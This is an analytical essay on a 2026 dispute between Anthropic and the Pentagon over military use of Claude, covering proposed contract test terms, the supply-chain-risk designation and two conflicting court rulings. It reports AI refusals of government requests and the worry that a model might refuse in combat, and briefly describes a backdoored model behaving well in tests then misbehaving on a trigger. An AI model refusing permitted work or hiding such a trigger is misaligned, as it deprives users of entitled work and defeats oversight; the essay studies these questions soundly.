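A contract could make permission depend on test results. Take Michael's example of a laser that shoots down drones while soldiers sleep, and suppose a supplier's model would control it. The supplier and the Pentagon agree that the worst likely mistake is firing at a friendly aircraft. Their contract might include these terms:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | This version of the model may control the laser at one named base |
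| Agreed test | An independent range runs 2,995 realistic trials, and the laser never fires at a friendly aircraft |
| Access to results | Cleared staff from both sides see every result |
| Review | Every six months, and after any shot at a friendly aircraft |
| Expiry | After one year, or as soon as the model changes |

Passing the test would show with 95% confidence that the laser wrongly fires in fewer than one in 1,000 such encounters. Permission would then follow without any further decision by the supplier, so no commander would have to ask for an exception during an attack. The supplier would know that the Pentagon had tested the model for this job and that the next version would not automatically receive the same permission.

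Agreeing on the test would be difficult. A supplier that disliked the intended use could demand a standard that no model could meet, and an impatient buyer could ask for trials only in easy conditions, such as clear weather. The two sides should therefore agree on the conditions and the pass mark before seeing any results.

The test would also clash with the January memo, in which Hegseth allows 30 days for deploying a new model. At 20 realistic trials a day, the test would take about 150 days. The range would need to run about 100 a day to finish in time. It would be simpler to keep the approved version in the laser while offices moved to the new one.

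Terms like these would help only with disagreements about performance. A perfect score would not address Amodei's objection to mass surveillance or his fear of a drone army under one person's control, so a contract would have to deal with those separately.

No public contract appears to contain all of these terms, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon seems to have proposed them all. Anthropic offered joint research on reliability but didn't say what result would lead it to lift its ban. Browne and Bailey's framework for military programs would make testing a condition of fielding a system, but they didn't propose it as contract language. GSA's clause is probably the closest in use. It lets the government test a model and withdraw it, but the reported terms don't require the model to pass a test before an agency starts using it. For high-impact civilian uses, M-25-21 separately requires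 testing but sets no pass mark.

The Pentagon's October contract language addresses readiness less directly. Contractors have 15 business days to respond when officials notify them that a model's output may break federal rules on truthfulness and ideological neutrality, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Officials may also ask how a supplier evaluated its model. But a neutral model that prioritizes accuracy can still make too many mistakes for a particular job.

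The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI already provide for some of the cooperation that an agreed test would need. The Intercept reports that the companies can receive test data for military uses and have promised to brief officials on their models' performance and to forecast risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. An independent test range would partly address her objection.

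OpenAI says the Pentagon also plans to form a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials, which could draft common tests. The 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were for two years, so if OpenAI's is replaced in mid-2027, the new agreement would be a convenient place to include those tests.

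## Who has the final say on whether a model is ready?

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. This designation lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on security grounds. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. A judge in California ruled mostly for the company in August. A divided appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon in September, but neither court decided whether Claude was ready to act alone.

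### Two laws about sabotage

Congress passed what is now Section 3252 of Title 10 in 2010, because it feared that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law that also covers other agencies. The wording of the two laws differs slightly, and the difference turned out to matter a great deal:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
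| Who might do harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | August 27: designation unlawful | September 25: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

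Under either law, the defense secretary must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The public orders of February 27 went much further than either law. Trump's covered every federal agency, and Hegseth's barred any company doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even if it had nothing to do with defence. The government later conceded that no statute authorized this. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days, or until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems.

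Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude within hours. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes a State Department message telling staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". A company working for the Food and Drug Administration replaced Claude with a competitor's model. These decisions had nothing to do with how well Claude performed, and their speed probably left little time to test replacements.

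### The Michael memo

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Emil Michael, its chief negotiator with Anthropic, wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, compared its claims with the evidence:

| Claim in the memo | Evidence before Lin |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation | Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model |
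| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic adds new data | A deployed model doesn't change; Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model first, and the government did not claim that its audit had found tampering |
| Anthropic wanted to approve operational decisions | Anthropic had sought no restrictions beyond its usage policy; Michael cited the disputed talk of calling the company for exceptions |

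The government did not dispute the evidence about deployed models, and its argument changed during the case. On March 17, Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually wrote that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

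That left the possibility that Anthropic would deliberately train a fault into a future Claude. This worry has some basis, since a model can behave perfectly in tests and then misbehave when it receives a particular signal. But any developer could do the same, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The claim about drift is also partly reasonable, since a model that never changes can still become less accurate if, for example, an enemy starts using new vehicles. But the Pentagon would have to watch for this with any supplier's model.

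Government lawyers also took a narrow view of the Section 3252 designation. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the lawyers said it did not stop a contractor with an ordinary licence from using Claude to write software for a Pentagon national security system. The Pentagon could forbid that separately. But if officials feared sabotage by Claude, code it had written should have worried them too.

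Lin concluded that the only factor unique to Anthropic was "trust". The memo said Anthropic's risk had risen partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that Section 3252 targets covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

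Michael's conduct weakened his case. On March 4, two days after he described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, in several sensitive areas.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and she did not order it to use Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Under her ruling, the Pentagon can decide that Claude is unsuitable for a job, but it can't use Section 3252 to label Anthropic an adversary for disagreeing.

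### Is training a model a way of manipulating it?

The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under Section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company did so with "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but held that the law applies to what a supplier does to a product, regardless of its motive.

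Katsas also relied on cases in which Claude had refused requests from government users. One refusal at issue in the litigation, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, is weak evidence about Claude Gov because the agency was using the commercial model, which had different restrictions. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage".

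Testing Claude on realistic requests can partly address that concern. It would be far cheaper than testing drones in flight and would reveal ordinary refusals, though not a deliberately hidden fault.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the definition. She warned that otherwise a contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith must accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's wording pointed to a different kind of threat.

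Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about sabotage. The majority's reading has some support in the text, since the 2018 law says "any person" where the earlier one says "an adversary". But it also covers a lot of ordinary business. National Law Review points out that it could apply to a company that can push software updates or cut off customers who don't pay. Every leading AI developer also trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with making biological weapons.

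The definition therefore barely distinguishes Anthropic from the suppliers that replaced it. On paper, OpenAI's control over its own safety software gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had over a deployed Claude. The June memorandum's ban on unapproved changes limits the risk of such an interruption, and it could have done the same with Anthropic.

The law's other conditions could still have made a difference. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon had less intrusive options, such as ending its contracts in the ordinary way. According to National Law Review, the majority accepted that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. But an agency would use such a review to find out whether a model is ready. Claude might be good at summarizing reports but unfit for missile defence, and the exclusion treats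 both uses the same way.

### How both rulings can stand

The courts applied different definitions to different official acts. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found Anthropic had no bad motive, but wrote that Section 4713 doesn't require a bad motive. So a supplier can be a supply-chain risk under one law but not the other.

The rulings are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government acted largely to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term. Lin also found no urgent reason to skip advance notice, but the D.C. Circuit thought later notice was enough because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to move quickly. Lin reviewed the angry public statements of February 27 as well as a formal designation, which may explain some of the difference. But Hegseth made both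 designations on the same day, so it seems unlikely that he meant only one of them as punishment.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It has already moved most of its classified AI work to other suppliers. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it in work for other customers. The scope of the ban is unclear in places. National Law Review asks whether it covers a contractor's payroll software that runs on Claude and indirectly supports a Pentagon contract, and notes that some companies may drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

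The outcomes of both cases could change. The government appealed Lin's preliminary order from March, but the two sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government will also challenge her August decision. On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

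In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those reversals show that a rehearing is possible, but judging how likely it is also requires knowing how often the full court left such rulings alone.

### One fact, two conclusions

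Anthropic and the government both based arguments on the unpredictability of AI models. Amodei gave it as a reason to keep people in control of weapons, while the government gave it as a reason to distrust the company that made the model. Two of the appeals judges seemed to agree with the government at a hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas saying that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao calling it "a fundamental black box".

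If nobody can predict what Claude will do, the Pentagon has good reason to be careful with it and with the models that replaced it, and even better reason not to let any of them choose targets alone. Similarly, if Anthropic can't fully predict Claude, it can't guarantee that Claude will carry out a legitimate order in a battle.

Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong thing, while the government feared that it would fail to attack when it should. Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. Suppose developers make a missile-defence model more cautious. It now fires at two of every 1,000 friendly aircraft instead of ten, but it misses 30 of every 1,000 incoming missiles instead of five. The cautious version is probably better near a busy airport in peacetime, but a ship's captain under heavy attack might want the original.

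Neither court weighed errors like these. Lin's March order, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, opens with Anthropic's claim that Claude "is not ready" for safe use in autonomous weapons, a claim she never had to rule on. The D.C. Circuit described how Claude could identify a target and launch a strike, but it did not discuss how accurately Claude would do so. When it refused to suspend the exclusion in April, that court had been reluctant to take on "judicial management" of how the military gets AI during a war. Judges can check whether officials obeyed the law and gave honest reasons, but somebody else has to decide whether the model works.

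### The developer

A developer has seen its model fail in thousands of ways that no customer has. Its warnings also deserve some credit because they can cost it money. Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract and later estimated that the government's actions, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. By contrast, a developer that calls its model ready usually makes a sale. Officials should therefore give more weight to a supplier's "not ready" than to its "ready", though a supplier can also profit from a reputation for caution.

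The main objection is that a developer doesn't know the mission and won't answer for it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline to do business with it. His distinction between refusing to sell a product and selling it with conditions is useful because commanders can plan more easily without a model than with one that might refuse.

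It doesn't fully fit this case, though, because the Pentagon had accepted the conditions when it began using Claude, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. A company's freedom to decline also matters little if a government can compel it to supply its model without limits, as Hegseth threatened to do.

Giving the developer no say at all also has a drawback, because officials need suppliers to be frank about their products' weaknesses. Four industry associations, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. In Lin's court, trade groups said their members feared similar treatment without any prior "findings or process". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the September ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. These groups represent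 companies that want fewer ways to lose government business, so their objections are predictable. But a supplier that has just watched Anthropic lose its place might well hesitate to tell the Pentagon that a model shouldn't do something.

### The military

Commanders know the mission, and they answer to elected leaders and the courts. Both rulings leave the choice of suppliers with the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks of new technology is part of the defense secretary's job.

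The problem with giving the Pentagon the final say is that it would be judging a product it is in a hurry to use. Its handling of the designation does not inspire confidence. Its regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing. Lin concluded that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if anyone had asked. Unlike a missile battery's commander, who may need to decide in seconds, the Pentagon could have spent a week checking whether a supplier can switch off its model.

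An autonomous weapon should get a more careful review under Directive 3000.09. But the senior officials who carry out the review all work for a secretary who puts speed first, and his deputy can waive the review.

People with long experience running the armed forces don't all think the Pentagon handled this well. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, as did Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Panetta and other former security officials have since urged the full court to rehear the case. One argument for the petition was that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI. Supporting Anthropic doesn't mean wanting companies to run military operations, since someone can believe that the military should decide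 how to use its weapons and also that it shouldn't blacklist a supplier for disagreeing.

### Congress

Amodei and Michael both said that Congress should set the rules. A law would bind both Anthropic and the Pentagon, and neither could change it alone. That would address Michael's complaint about unelected executives making policy and Anthropic's worry that the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

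Congress's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress has done much less about other weapons. The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes a plan for an autonomous warfare command, which covers who tests weapons. Neither that plan nor the proposal to notify Congress of waived reviews would set a standard for how reliable a weapon has to be.

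The fiscal 2027 act was apparently still unfinished at the end of November, since a November 30 Pentagon memo included a plan for creating the command without new legislation. No federal law passed in 2026 appears to settle the question that Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed.

Congress moves too slowly to approve individual models. A supplier that releases a new version every 60 days will release six between one annual defence act and the next. Laws also outlast the technology they were written for. When Congress drafted the 2018 supply-chain law, it probably wasn't considering whether a company "manipulates" a chatbot by training it to refuse requests. Eight years later, three judges had to decide that question by interpreting a single word.

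Reporting requirements are a more realistic tool, but they work only if somebody reads the reports. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. Lin found that he sent six identical notices with no such discussion. The committees apparently did not ask for more.

### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

An agreement between governments could in principle limit all their militaries at once. After Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

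The leaders' own accounts were vaguer. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

Even if Bessent's account is accurate, the commitment could mean very little, because a person is "involved" in a decision whether she approves each shot or only launches a drone that chooses its own targets. Neither government appears to have explained which kind of involvement it meant, or how the other could check compliance.

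An earlier agreement was narrower and clearer. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are rare, and leaders already want to make them themselves, so they gave up little by making that promise. A similar promise about drones would be harder to make, because each military fears that the other's drones will be faster without a person in charge. It would also be harder to verify, because a software change could let a drone that waits for approval one day act alone the next.

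### Independent testers

A tester with no stake in the sale or the deadline could have settled some of the facts that Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about, such as how often Claude Gov refuses a legitimate military request or mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Neither side published figures for either during the dispute. If both had accepted one set of results, Anthropic would have had to say what score would change its mind, and the Pentagon what score was too low.

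Testers would need access to both the model and classified missions, and the Pentagon has good reasons to keep the results from its enemies. Outside evaluators are also scarce and depend on AI companies for access to models. The government could employ its own evaluators, but Hegseth has been shrinking the Pentagon's independent test office.

A tester shouldn't have the final say either. It could report that the more cautious missile-defence model fires at eight fewer friendly aircraft in every 1,000 and misses 25 more incoming missiles, and warn that these results apply only to clear weather. But whether to accept that trade-off depends on who is under attack and who is flying nearby. The decision belongs to a commander who will have to answer for it, and who should have to see the tester's figures first.
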